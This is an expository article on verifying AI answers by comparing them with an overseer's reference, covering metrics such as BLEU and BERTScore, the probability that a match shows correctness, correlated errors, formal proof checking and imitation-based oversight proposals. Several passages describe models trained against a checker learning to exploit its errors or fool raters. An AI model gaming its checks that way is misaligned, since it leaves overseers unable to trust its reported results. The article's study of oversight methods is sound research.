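# When comparing an overseer's own answer with a model's answer fails as verification

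## Checking an answer by comparing it with another

In answer comparison, an overseer checks an AI model's answer by working out its own answer to the same question independently, and accepts the model's answer if the two match. The overseer is the person or model that decides whether the answer is acceptable. Teachers do much the same when they mark homework from an answer key. The method appeals to people who supervise AI because it does not require them to follow the model's reasoning.

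A reviewer who reads the model's answer before writing their own may agree with it for bad reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) discuss two of these reasons in *Confirmation bias*. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour whatever supports a belief one already holds. A reviewer who writes down an answer before reading the model's has at least one judgement that the model's answer could not have influenced.

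### The procedure

In full, the procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The overseer answers the same question without seeing the model's answer. The overseer's version becomes the *reference answer*, the one against which the model's answer has to hold up. In many applications an answer key takes its place.
3. A person, a formula or another model compares the two answers and produces a *comparison score*, which can be any measure of how well an answer matches the reference.
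4. The overseer sets a threshold for the score.
5. The model's answer passes if its score reaches the threshold and fails if it does not.

The rule is to accept the model's answer $a$ when its comparison score against the reference $a^*$ is at least the threshold $\tau$, or $s(a, a^*) \geq \tau$. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), a study of grading methods for question-answering systems, applies this rule to a continuous similarity score. Some scores take only the values 0 and 1, so any threshold between them gives the same result. An *answer checker* is a program or model that compares an answer with a reference and returns accept or reject.

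The verdict can be wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* passes a wrong answer as correct, and a *false rejection* fails a correct answer as wrong. Many papers write "false positive" and "false negative" instead. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checkers, express the two rates as conditional probabilities:

$$\rho^+ = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{answer wrong}), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{answer correct})$$

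Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. No threshold eliminates both unless every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

Comparison differs from *direct checking*, which tests whether an answer meets the task's requirements without reference to any other answer. Examples of direct checking include running a program against a set of tests and substituting a proposed solution back into an equation. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the distinction by giving each question $Q$ a set $\mathcal{A}_Q$ of correct answers. A direct check tests whether the model's answer belongs to that set, while a comparison tests whether it is equivalent, given the question, to one particular member of the set.

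Whether it is easier to match an answer to a reference or to check it directly depends on the task. Chandak and colleagues expect matching to be easier in many cases, because a grader who has the right answer doesn't need to solve the problem. Their counterexample is the task of drawing a graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a closed loop. A program can search any graph for a loop. To compare the graph with a reference, it would have to work out whether the two have the same structure under different labels. Even then, a mismatch wouldn't show that the answer was wrong, because many graphs with different structures contain loops. When the reference comes from an overseer instead of an answer key, the overseer still has to solve the problem.

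The comparison commonly fails in three ways. First, many different answers may be correct. Two friends can recommend different restaurants in Rome and both be right, but a checker that expects a match will wrongly reject a correct answer. Second, similar wording may hide a substantive error. "Take one tablet every eight hours" and "take eight tablets every hour" share most of their words, so a checker that counts words may accept the dangerous one. Third, a model may be optimised to score well on the comparison, like a pupil who learns that the teacher marks by keywords and fills every essay with them. Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when a score keeps rising through changes that no longer improve quality. As a result, a checker can be reliable on ordinary answers but often wrong about answers from a model trained against it.

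All of this assumes that the overseer's answer is correct. If the overseer and the model make the same mistake, their answers will match, however good the comparison is.

### Methods of comparison

The simplest comparison score is exact match. A program normalises both answers to remove differences that should not count, then tests whether the resulting strings are identical. In *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, normalisation removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and an answer counts as correct if it matches any one of several human answers. Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer when the reference is right, but it rejects many answers that a person would accept. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) collected cases from the same benchmark,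 including a question about rising sea levels for which the reference was "50–140 cm" and the model gave the same range in metres, "0.5–1.4 m". This is less of a problem for mathematical answers, because a program can often work out that two expressions are equal.

Word overlap gives partial credit. The usual version for short answers, which *SQuAD* uses, treats each answer as an unordered bag of words. *Precision* is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, *recall* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, and the score, F1, combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Bulian and colleagues show that this can mislead, using a question about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problem. The reference was "NP is not equal to co-NP", and the model answered "P is not equal to NP". Five of the six words match, so the F1 is above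 0.8, but the answer is wrong because it is about a different pair of classes.

For longer texts the best-known overlap score is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation. BLEU counts *n-grams*, runs of $n$ consecutive words, so that word order has some influence. For each length $n$, usually from one to four, it takes the precision

$$p_n = \frac{\text{n-grams in the output that match the reference}}{\text{all n-grams in the output}}$$

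where each n-gram in the reference can match only once. Without that restriction, an output consisting of "the" repeated four times would earn full marks against any reference that contained the word. BLEU then averages the precisions geometrically and multiplies the result by a *brevity penalty*:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \leq r \end{cases}$$

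Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. The penalty is needed because precision alone favours short outputs. A two-word translation could have perfect precision if both words appear in the reference.

An example in *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) shows that such counting can miss similar meaning. The reference is "people like foreign cars". The sentence "people like visiting places abroad" shares two of its five words and one of its four word pairs with the reference, so with $N = 2$ it scores $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.25} \approx 0.32$. "Consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same as the reference but scores zero, because it shares only one word and no word pair with it. *ROUGE* (2004) describes BLEU's counterpart for summaries, also called ROUGE, as a family of recall-oriented scores that count the n-grams, word sequences and word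 pairs a machine summary shares with summaries by people.

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to deal with paraphrase. It uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words or pieces of words (tokens). Tokens with related meanings tend to get similar lists, and the same word gets different lists in different sentences. The method pairs each token in the reference with the most similar token in the model's answer, and the other way round. If every embedding is a vector of length one, the similarity of two tokens is the product $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{y}$, and

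$$R = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{x \in a^*} \max_{y \in a} \mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{y}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{y \in a} \max_{x \in a^*} \mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{y}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

"Imported" can now get credit for being close to "foreign". An optional weighting makes rare words count more than common ones. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaling that sets the average score of randomly paired sentences to zero. Rescaling doesn't change how the answers rank, but any threshold has to be adjusted, because a score of 0.8 on the raw scale is not equivalent to 0.8 on the rescaled one. Similar embeddings also don't guarantee the same meaning. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that a sentence and its negation may have similar representations.

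In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) at the translation company Unbabel present a metric that, unlike these scores, is trained on human judgments of quality. It takes the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference translation. A multilingual language model converts each into a vector, and a small network predicts a quality score from the translation vector, the reference vector, and the products and differences that relate the translation vector to the other two. Training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and human ratings. In one rating scheme that the paper uses, annotators mark errors by severity. A minor error counts for one point, a major error for five and a critical one for ten, before an adjustment for length. A metric trained on such data can in principle learn that one wrong word matters more than ten harmless substitutions, which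 BLEU cannot. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains that another version of COMET scores a translation from the source alone, without a reference, so that version belongs with direct checking.

The last method is to ask a model whether two answers are equivalent, which requires a definition of equivalence. Bulian and colleagues say an answer can replace the reference if it keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. This relation is asymmetric. When asked what acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, a model answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", while the reference was just "HIV/AIDS". Human raters accepted the longer answer, but replacing it with the shorter one would lose information. Equivalence also depends on the question, which BLEU and BERTScore do not take as an input. For example, "secondary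 school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question was which *teachers* are retiring.

Bulian and colleagues trained a small language model on human judgements of this kind. Chandak and colleagues instead prompt a general-purpose model with the question, the reference and the response, which they call *answer matching*. They require the question to be specific enough that the reference, or a paraphrase of it, is the only correct answer. The one-way definition is awkward for oversight when the model knows more than its overseer. The model will often give the fuller answer, and whoever compares the two must then check the extra material directly, because the reference can't show whether it is true.

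### Where people use comparison

Benchmark scoring is the oldest and largest use of this kind of comparison. Machine translation researchers have relied on it for two decades, and question-answering benchmarks such as *SQuAD* depend on it. Any single verdict matters little here because a benchmark reports an average over many answers.

They are higher in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a training method in which an automatic check of each answer supplies the reward. Gupta and Joshi credit the term to the training recipe of a model called Tülu 3 and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1. In outline, the model produces a group of answers to one question, a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, measures each answer against its own group:

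$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a checker accepts two answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the formula gives about +1.7 to each accepted answer and about −0.6 to each rejected one. It has no term for whether the checker was right, so a wrongly accepted answer gets the same +1.7 as a correct one. For mathematics, the check is usually a comparison with an answer key, and a crude checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. For code, it is usually a set of tests, which check the answer directly. Some proposals reward a model for matching what its overseer would have answered.

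Studies of human oversight use a looser form of comparison. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants decide first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. Recchia and colleagues use a similar design in research on *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people can supervise models more capable than themselves. Their participants assign probabilities to the possible answers before and after talking to a model. In these experiments, researchers use the person's first answer to see what the advice changed, without applying a formula to reach a verdict. Raees and Papangelis describe one popular pair of measures that counts only cases of initial disagreement: how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right resist wrong advice. These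 measures leave out cases where the person and model agree from the start, even when both are wrong.

Working systems also use this design. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents in which reviewers must finish their own assessment before they see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side with evidence from the document, so the reviewer can check disputed points directly. British breast screening has long had two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an AI system replaces the second reader. As *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* notes, the second reader in such programmes may or may not know the first reader's decision,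 and the second answer is independent only if they do not.

Whether to recall a patient is about as simple as an answer gets, so differences in wording don't complicate the comparison. Even so, two readers can both say "recall" because of different spots on the image. Warren and colleagues studied two screening centres, one of which sends only disagreements to arbitration by further readers. The other also sends cases in which both readers chose recall, rather than treating their agreement as final.

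### Meta-evaluation

*Meta-evaluation* tests whether a comparison metric measures what its users think it does, by checking how closely its scores agree with trusted judgements, usually human ones. This is necessary because all reference-based scoring assumes, as Oliva and colleagues point out, that greater similarity to the reference means better quality. The formulas for BLEU and BERTScore do not guarantee this. The assumption may hold for one kind of text and fail for another, and many metrics are now used for tasks they were not designed for.

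Researchers measure a metric's agreement with people either at the *segment level*, by checking whether it scores individual outputs as people do, or at the *system level*, by checking whether it ranks whole systems correctly by their average score. A metric can do well on systems and badly on segments, because errors on individual answers partly cancel out over a large test set. That cancellation doesn't help an overseer who has to accept or reject one answer. According to Oliva and colleagues, the older metrics BLEU and ROUGE were both initially validated only at the system level.

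There are several ways to express agreement. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, the report of an annual contest for translation metrics, set out the trade-off. Pearson's correlation takes account of how large the differences between scores are, but it assumes a straight-line relation and a few extreme cases can distort it. Ranking measures look only at which of two outputs scores higher. Rei and colleagues used one of these, a variant of Kendall's tau:

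$$\tau_K = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{concordant} + \text{discordant}}$$

A pair of translations is concordant if the metric gives a higher score to the translation that people preferred, and discordant if it gives that translation a lower or equal score. A metric with 75 concordant pairs and 25 discordant pairs gets 0.5.

Even when the correlation is good, an overseer still does not know where to set the threshold or how many wrong answers will pass it. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the natural test is to compare the checker's decisions with human decisions on the same answers and count the false acceptances and false rejections. Percentage agreement can make a checker look better than it is. If 90 per cent of the answers are correct, a checker that accepts everything agrees with people 90 per cent of the time but catches no errors. Chandak and colleagues use Scott's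 $\pi$, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and gives this checker a score slightly below zero.

Meta-evaluation has a limit that matters especially for oversight, because people can supply trusted judgements only for questions on which they can tell a good answer from a bad one. When a model works beyond its raters' competence, there are no trusted judgements to test the metric against, and overseers have to rely on the metric's record on easier questions.

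## What agreement and disagreement can prove

Even a metric that agrees perfectly with human judgement only measures whether two answers match, not whether the model's answer is correct. An overseer can use basic probability to work out how strongly a match or mismatch indicates that the model's answer is right or wrong.

### The evidence in a match

Let the model be right with probability $p$ and the overseer with probability $q$. Assume for now that they are independent, so that knowing whether one is right gives no clue about the other. Three more probabilities describe the comparison:

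- $s$ is the chance that two right answers match. It is 1 if the question has a single right answer and the comparison recognises every wording of it.
- $c$ is the chance that two wrong answers match.
- $e$ is the chance that a wrong answer matches a right reference, as when "eight tablets every hour" passes for "one tablet every eight hours".

A right answer can match a right reference. A wrong answer can match either because the overseer made the same mistake or because the comparison missed the difference. So

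$$P(\text{match and right}) = pqs$$

$$P(\text{match and wrong}) = (1-p)(1-q)c + (1-p)qe$$

The chance that a matching answer is right is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and an overseer 70% of the time. Each question has ten possible answers, one of them right, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine, so $c = 1/9$. Let $s = 1$ and $e = 0$. Out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 630, and those answers all match. Both are wrong on 30, and about three of those match by coincidence. A match therefore raises the chance that the model is right from 90% to 99.5%. The answers differ on the other 367 questions, and the model is right on 270 of those, or 74%.

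It helps to write the same result as odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{qs}{(1-q)c + qe}$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence, and $p$ does not appear in it. The numerator is the share of right answers that pass, which is 1 minus the false rejection rate $\rho^-$, and the denominator is the false acceptance rate $\rho^+$. In the example the fraction is 21, so a match raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 189 to 1. If the fraction is 1, a match leaves the odds unchanged, and if it is below 1, a match lowers them.

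The table shows what happens when one or two of the numbers change. Each row keeps the original values except where it gives new ones.

| Case | Chance the model is right, before comparing | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer ($s=1$, $e=0$) | 90% | 99.5% | 74% |
| Many right answers ($s=0.2$) | 90% | 97% | 89% |
| Many right answers, careless comparison ($s=0.2$, $e=0.1$) | 90% | 92% | 90% |
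| Overseer repeats 60% of the model's errors ($s=1$) | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| Better model ($p=0.99$, $s=1$) | 99% | 99.95% | 97% |

$s$ would be 0.2 if a question had five equally good answers and the model and the overseer each picked one at random. In that case, only 126 of the model's 900 right answers match the overseer's. A mismatch lowers the chance that the model is right by only one point, to 89%, because most right answers don't match either. A match is still fairly good evidence that the model is right, but the overseer gets one on only 13% of questions.

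Lowering the threshold would reduce these false rejections if the rejected answers were paraphrases of the reference. It would not help with restaurants in Rome, because two different restaurants are still different under a more lenient comparison. If $s$ stays at 0.2 while $e$ rises to 0.1, a model's answer that matches has a 92% chance of being right. The formulas leave out right answers that match a wrong reference, and if those also matched 10% of the time, the figure would be 94%. Once $e$ passes about 15%, a match makes the model's answer less likely to be right than it was before the comparison. Training a model against the comparison can raise $e$ in the same way.

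### When the model outgrows the overseer

Suppose the model improves until it is right 99% of the time, while the overseer stays at 70%. The overseer still disagrees with about 307 answers in 1,000, but 297 of those answers are now correct. The false rejection rate, $1 - qs$, stays at 30% as the model improves because it depends only on the overseer and the comparison.

If this overseer settled every mismatch in their own favour, they would correct seven of the model's errors and replace 297 right answers with wrong ones. Even with the original 90% model, they would correct 70 errors and spoil 270 right answers. When each question has one right answer, replacing the model's answer with the overseer's improves accuracy only if $q$ is greater than $p$, and an overseer who is more accurate than the model has little reason to ask it.

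Mismatches are more useful for deciding which answers to check. Nearly all of the 99% model's ten errors are among its 307 mismatches, so an overseer with some other way to check answers could skip the ones that match. But the work per error grows as the model becomes more accurate. The overseer examines about four answers for each error found with the 90% model, and about 32 with the 99% model.

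The overseer's accuracy may also fall, since people tend to give more capable models harder questions. If $q$ drops to 0.3 for the earlier 90% model, a match still raises the chance of correctness to 97%, but only 28% of answers match. At $q = 0.1$, the overseer does no better than picking one of the ten options at random. The fraction in the odds formula is then 1, so a match doesn't change the chance that the model's answer is correct.

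A confidently wrong overseer can do worse than one who guesses. If $q = 0$, every match pairs two wrong answers, so agreement would prove that the model had made a mistake. Experts have been in roughly this position. Multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^\omega$ steps, and researchers had been trying to find the smallest possible $\omega$ since the late 1960s. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues over the decades who were extremely confident that $\omega$ is 2. In November 2026 the AI company OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. An overseer as confident as those colleagues would have rejected the correct answer. Aaronson had doubted that $\omega$ was 2 but had no strong argument for a larger value.

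OpenAI describes a similar case in geometry. The question was how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that a construction based on a square grid was essentially the best possible. Mathematicians widely believed this for decades, but an OpenAI model disproved it.

### When the errors are not independent

Polling more experts on matrix multiplication wouldn't have helped, because many of them held the same belief. The calculation so far assumed no such shared beliefs. Suppose instead that the overseer is still right on 70% of the questions the model gets right, but repeats 60% of the model's errors. With one right answer per question, 630 right answers match, as before, but the comparison now lets through 60 of the model's 100 errors instead of three. A match therefore raises the chance that the model is correct only from 90% to 91%.

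Coincidence between wrong answers could not do this much harm unless the overseer's and the model's errors were also dependent. Suppose everyone who gets a question wrong gives the same wrong answer, so that $c = 1$, but the overseer is no more likely to err when the model does. The overseer would then be wrong on only 30 of the model's 100 errors, and an answer they agreed on would still have a 95% chance of being correct. To match 60 of those errors, the overseer has to be wrong more often on questions the model gets wrong than on the rest.

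There is good reason to expect an overseer and a model to sometimes give the same wrong answer. Some questions are hard for everyone, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous or the relevant fact is obscure. Difficulty alone doesn't make two answers match, since there may be many ways to get a question wrong, but often one mistake is much more tempting than the rest. Two students who drop the same minus sign will get the same wrong number, and two people who learned history from the same faulty textbook will give the same wrong date.

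Language models are often trained on much the same text, and experiments have found that they make the same errors more often than chance would predict. In the extreme case, an overseer that is a copy of the model and always gives the same output for the same question would agree with every answer, right or wrong. A human overseer's mistakes may differ more from the model's, but less so if the person looks up the answer on a page that a similar model wrote.

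The overseer's accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the model's errors the comparison will miss. Of two overseers who both score about 70% on a test, one could let through 3% of the model's errors and the other 60%. To measure this share, one can take the questions that the model got wrong and count how often the overseer gave the same wrong answer. Like the meta-evaluation of a metric, this works only where someone knows the right answers.

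Dependence can also help the overseer. Someone who is weak overall but reliable where the model tends to fail, such as on long arithmetic, will rarely match its errors. That person may be better at catching mistakes than a stronger overseer who makes errors similar to the model's.

### The cost of matching and of direct checking

Chandak and colleagues describe when answering a question yourself proves that someone else's answer is right or wrong. They imagine a solver that is always right. If a question has exactly one correct answer, one call to the solver is enough, because the other answer is correct only if it is equivalent to the solver's. In the terms used above, $q$ and $s$ are both 1 and $e$ is 0. If a question has several correct answers, even a perfect solver isn't enough.

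The reverse, using a checker to find an answer, works much less well. Someone with a perfect checker could try every possible string until one passed, but the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Chandak and colleagues conclude that, if P ≠ NP, answering a question that has one correct answer is harder than checking a proposed answer. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes" that quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ.

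A proper sudoku has only one solution, so an overseer can check a completed grid by comparing it with their own, but they have to solve the puzzle first. They can also check the grid directly, by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box and making sure that the printed digits are unchanged. This takes a minute or two, and even someone who can't solve hard sudokus can do it.

In the task of drawing a graph with a loop, a program can do the direct check by following the graph's lines and noting which points it has visited, in time that grows in proportion to the number of points and lines. To compare two graphs $X$ and $Y$, it has to look for a one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of their points such that

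$$uv \text{ is a line in } X \iff \pi(u)\pi(v) \text{ is a line in } Y$$

With 20 points there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ pairings, too many to try one by one. Finding out whether a suitable pairing exists is the *graph isomorphism* problem.

Chandak and colleagues call this problem, graph isomorphism, NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody has shown that, and there is strong evidence against it. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, give an algorithm that solves it for any two graphs with $n$ points in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but far more slowly than $2^n$. If graph isomorphism were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have an algorithm with a similar bound on its steps, which few researchers expect. Nobody has found an algorithm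 that takes only a fixed power of $n$ steps on all graphs, but existing programs compare most graphs quickly in practice.

Chandak and colleagues are right that the direct check is simpler here, but even an instant comparison would be of little use, because so many graphs are correct. On four points there are five structurally different graphs with a loop, so two people who each choose one at random will match one time in five, the $s = 0.2$ of the earlier example. On ten points there are about 12 million such graphs, so almost every mismatch would be between two correct answers.

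Direct checking also has limits. An overseer can easily confirm that a delivery route visits all 50 towns, but confirming that no shorter route exists is much harder. An overseer can't verify a painter's date of birth just by looking at it, so they have to find the date somewhere and compare. Asking a model whether an answer seems right, without giving it a reference, is also direct checking, and in Chandak and colleagues' experiments it agreed with human graders less well than matching did. But Chandak and colleagues also say that translation, summarisation, theorem proving and coding don't reduce to answer matching. For these tasks they suggest running the code or grading against a list of criteria.

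### An answer that no overseer had

A result from November 2026 shows that direct checking can verify answers well beyond what an overseer could have worked out. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and MRI scanners and mobile phones use it constantly. Since 1965, the standard way to compute it for $N$ samples, the fast Fourier transform, has taken about $N \log N$ operations. Whether the factor of $\log N$ was necessary remained open.

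Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes the answer that OpenAI published on 24 November. The answer applies to linear circuits, in which each gate computes a weighted sum of two values already available. OpenAI proved that the transform needs at least a constant times $N\sqrt{\log N}$ gates, and that $N(\log N)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ gates are enough for any $\varepsilon > 0$.

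An overseer who tried to answer the question independently a few months earlier would have had little evidence to use. The best guess might well have been $N \log N$. A 1973 proof showed that this many operations are necessary, but only for circuits in which no constant exceeds 1 in absolute value. Without such restrictions, nobody had proved that any explicitly given transformation of this type needs more than a number of gates proportional to $N$. The overseer's answer would probably have differed from OpenAI's, and the mismatch would have shown only that the overseer didn't know the answer.

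Running a program would not have proved the lower bound either, because a test can show that one circuit works, but the bound rules out every smaller circuit, including ones that nobody has thought of. OpenAI therefore supplied a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small program called the kernel checks step by step. Maier reports that a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the proof on an Apple computer in about four hours and found no unfinished steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement to 1/3, the checking tool rejected it.

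The overseer still has to make sure that the proof answers the right question, because a flawless proof of some other statement would also pass. This is much less work than finding the answer, since the formal statement is short. It defines a gate, the smallest number of gates that computes a transformation exactly, and the Fourier transform. Maier compared the statement with the paper and found that the two agree. The paper also includes a conclusion about multiplying polynomials, which the Lean proof does not cover, so an overseer would have to check that part separately.

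## Proposals that train a model to match its overseer

An overseer can also use comparison as a training goal, so that the model learns to match the overseer's answers more often. The appeal of this approach is safety. In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat" AI, which predicts what its user would do and then does it. A perfect copycat would never do anything its user wouldn't do, which rules out most catastrophes in an easily understood way.

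People are bad at many of the tasks they might give an AI, but Christiano doesn't think this rules out training a model to imitate a person, because the model could imitate someone who has other AI tools to help. He sees a bigger problem, which is that most real systems can't copy a person exactly, and their closest copy may be terrible.

### The block-stacking argument

Christiano's example is a person who is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only by taking ten seconds. It can also fail, in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. Let $f$ be the share of attempts in which the robot fails:

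| | Quick success | Slow success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Robot | 0 | $1-f$ | $f$ |

If the person and the robot each make one attempt, they do the same thing only when both fail, which has probability $0.05f$. The robot maximises this probability by failing every time ($f = 1$), and it then matches the person in 5% of attempts. A robot that always stacks the blocks slowly never matches the person.

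A more refined measure gives the same answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the robot's behaviour $R$ to the person's behaviour $H$ is

$$D(R \,\|\, H) = \sum_x R(x) \ln \frac{R(x)}{H(x)}$$

and it is large when the robot often does things that the person rarely does. For a robot that always fails, it is $\ln(1/0.05) = \ln 20$, or about 3.0. A slow success has probability zero for the person, so a robot that stacks slowly even once in a million attempts has an infinite divergence.

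Much imitation learning minimises the divergence in the other direction, $D(H \,\|\, R)$. This is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never succeeds quickly. If it had some tiny, fixed chance of quick success, it could change only the $-0.05 \ln f$ term of the divergence. That term is smallest when $f$ is as large as possible, so the robot would still fail whenever it didn't succeed quickly.

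Christiano adds that always failing makes the robot hardest to tell apart from the person, but this depends on the test. A judge who sees a single attempt, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, can identify its source 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly. A judge who sees one attempt from each side by side can tell them apart 97.5% of the time if the robot always fails, and 99.9% of the time if it usually stacks slowly.

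The argument also depends on what the comparison measures. If the score recorded only whether the tower was standing at the end, a slow success would match the person 95% of the time and the robot would learn to stack. But someone would have to decide that speed doesn't matter. Such decisions are easy for blocks and much harder for a legal brief, and copying was supposed to make them unnecessary. Christiano's fallback is to maximise a score, such as a rater's judgement of how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour.

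### Meeting halfway

The robot would have something useful to copy if the person slowed down. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano turns this into a game between the overseer, the model and a second AI system, the evaluator, which tries to tell their outputs apart. The overseer must always complete the task but tries to do it in a way that looks like the model's work. The model only tries to make its output look like the overseer's.

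Playing the game for every decision would take far too much human time, so Christiano describes a counterfactual version:

1. The model receives information about the situation and chooses an action $x$. Most of the time the system simply carries it out.
2. Occasionally, either at random or because another system suspects a mistake, everything pauses before $x$ happens and the overseer steps in.
3. The overseer studies the situation without seeing $x$. The evaluator hasn't seen $x$ either, and the overseer can question it to learn how it will tell the two apart.
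4. The overseer produces an action $x'$ that reflects what the model should do and is likely to pass for the model's work.
5. The evaluator sees both actions and guesses which is whose. If it is right, it gets a payoff of 1 and the model gets −1. If it is wrong, the payoffs are reversed.

The model chooses every action to maximise the reward it would expect if a check took place, so rare checks can shape all of its behaviour.

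This game would still reward failure if the original block-stacker were the overseer. The evaluator would catch a slow-stacking robot every time, giving it a payoff of −1. A robot that always fails would get slightly more, −0.95, because the evaluator has to guess when both piles collapse. If the overseer instead takes ten seconds and always succeeds, a robot that does the same is indistinguishable from the overseer and has an expected payoff of 0, while a robot that always fails gets −1.

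The overseer's adaptation therefore answers the block-stacking objection, but only for tasks within what Christiano calls the *intersection* of the two players' abilities, meaning tasks that both can do in ways the evaluator can't tell apart. If the overseer can move only by walking and the model only by crawling, moving is outside the intersection. More formally, the scheme fails if the evaluator can learn to divide the ways of doing the task into two sets, one containing no method the overseer can learn and the other no method the model can learn. A task that the overseer can't do is always outside the intersection. Christiano proposes extending the overseer's abilities with AI assistants, but is unsure how often that would work.

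Even an overseer who tries to act only in ways the model can match has to find out which of their behaviors distinguish them from it. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts, uses a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star that the AI can't learn to reach. The evaluator may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". The AI then keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. If the human can read the evaluator's rule, they can stop collecting stars and retrain the evaluator. Christiano expects this to be much harder in general, for example when people and AI systems take different kinds of paths through the game.

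The scheme also assumes that the evaluator can learn to tell success at the task from failure. Otherwise, it might pass work that only looks successful. But an evaluator with this ability could check answers directly, so the comparison doesn't avoid the hardest part of verification.

### Imitation or rating

The same choice arises in *iterated amplification*, a plan for building a capable model in stages. A person answers questions with help from the current model, training gives the model some of the pair's combined ability, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares two versions. In imitative amplification, the model learns to give the answer the assisted person would give. In approval-based amplification, it learns to give answers that the assisted person rates highly.

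A model trained perfectly by imitation would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. This is attractive because all the planning would come from people, whom the designers can choose and instruct. But the model would be no better than that tree. If some problems need a sudden insight that people can't break down into smaller steps, the model won't solve them. The block-stacking problem can also return, because a person who consults many copies of the model may do things that no single copy can reproduce.

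Rating would reward the robot for stacking slowly. People also often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to have one, so a rated model can get credit for an argument that no person would have thought of. Hubinger suggests that ratings may carry more information for training than a simple measure of distance from the overseer's answer.

Training also rewards answers that exploit the overseer's mistakes. Suppose an overseer gives top marks to one bad answer in a thousand. A model that offers one answer at random will rarely benefit, but a search through 10,000 bad answers will find about ten that fool the overseer. Hubinger worries about convincing ideas that turn out to be useless. People will notice the problem if these ideas fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, rating answers will seem to work better than it does.

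Hubinger also mentions a hybrid in a footnote, where the overseer rates an answer by its distance from what they would have done *before* seeing it. In the limit, this leads back to the tree of people. The hybrid uses answer comparison as a training reward, so the model gets no credit for an answer better than the overseer's.

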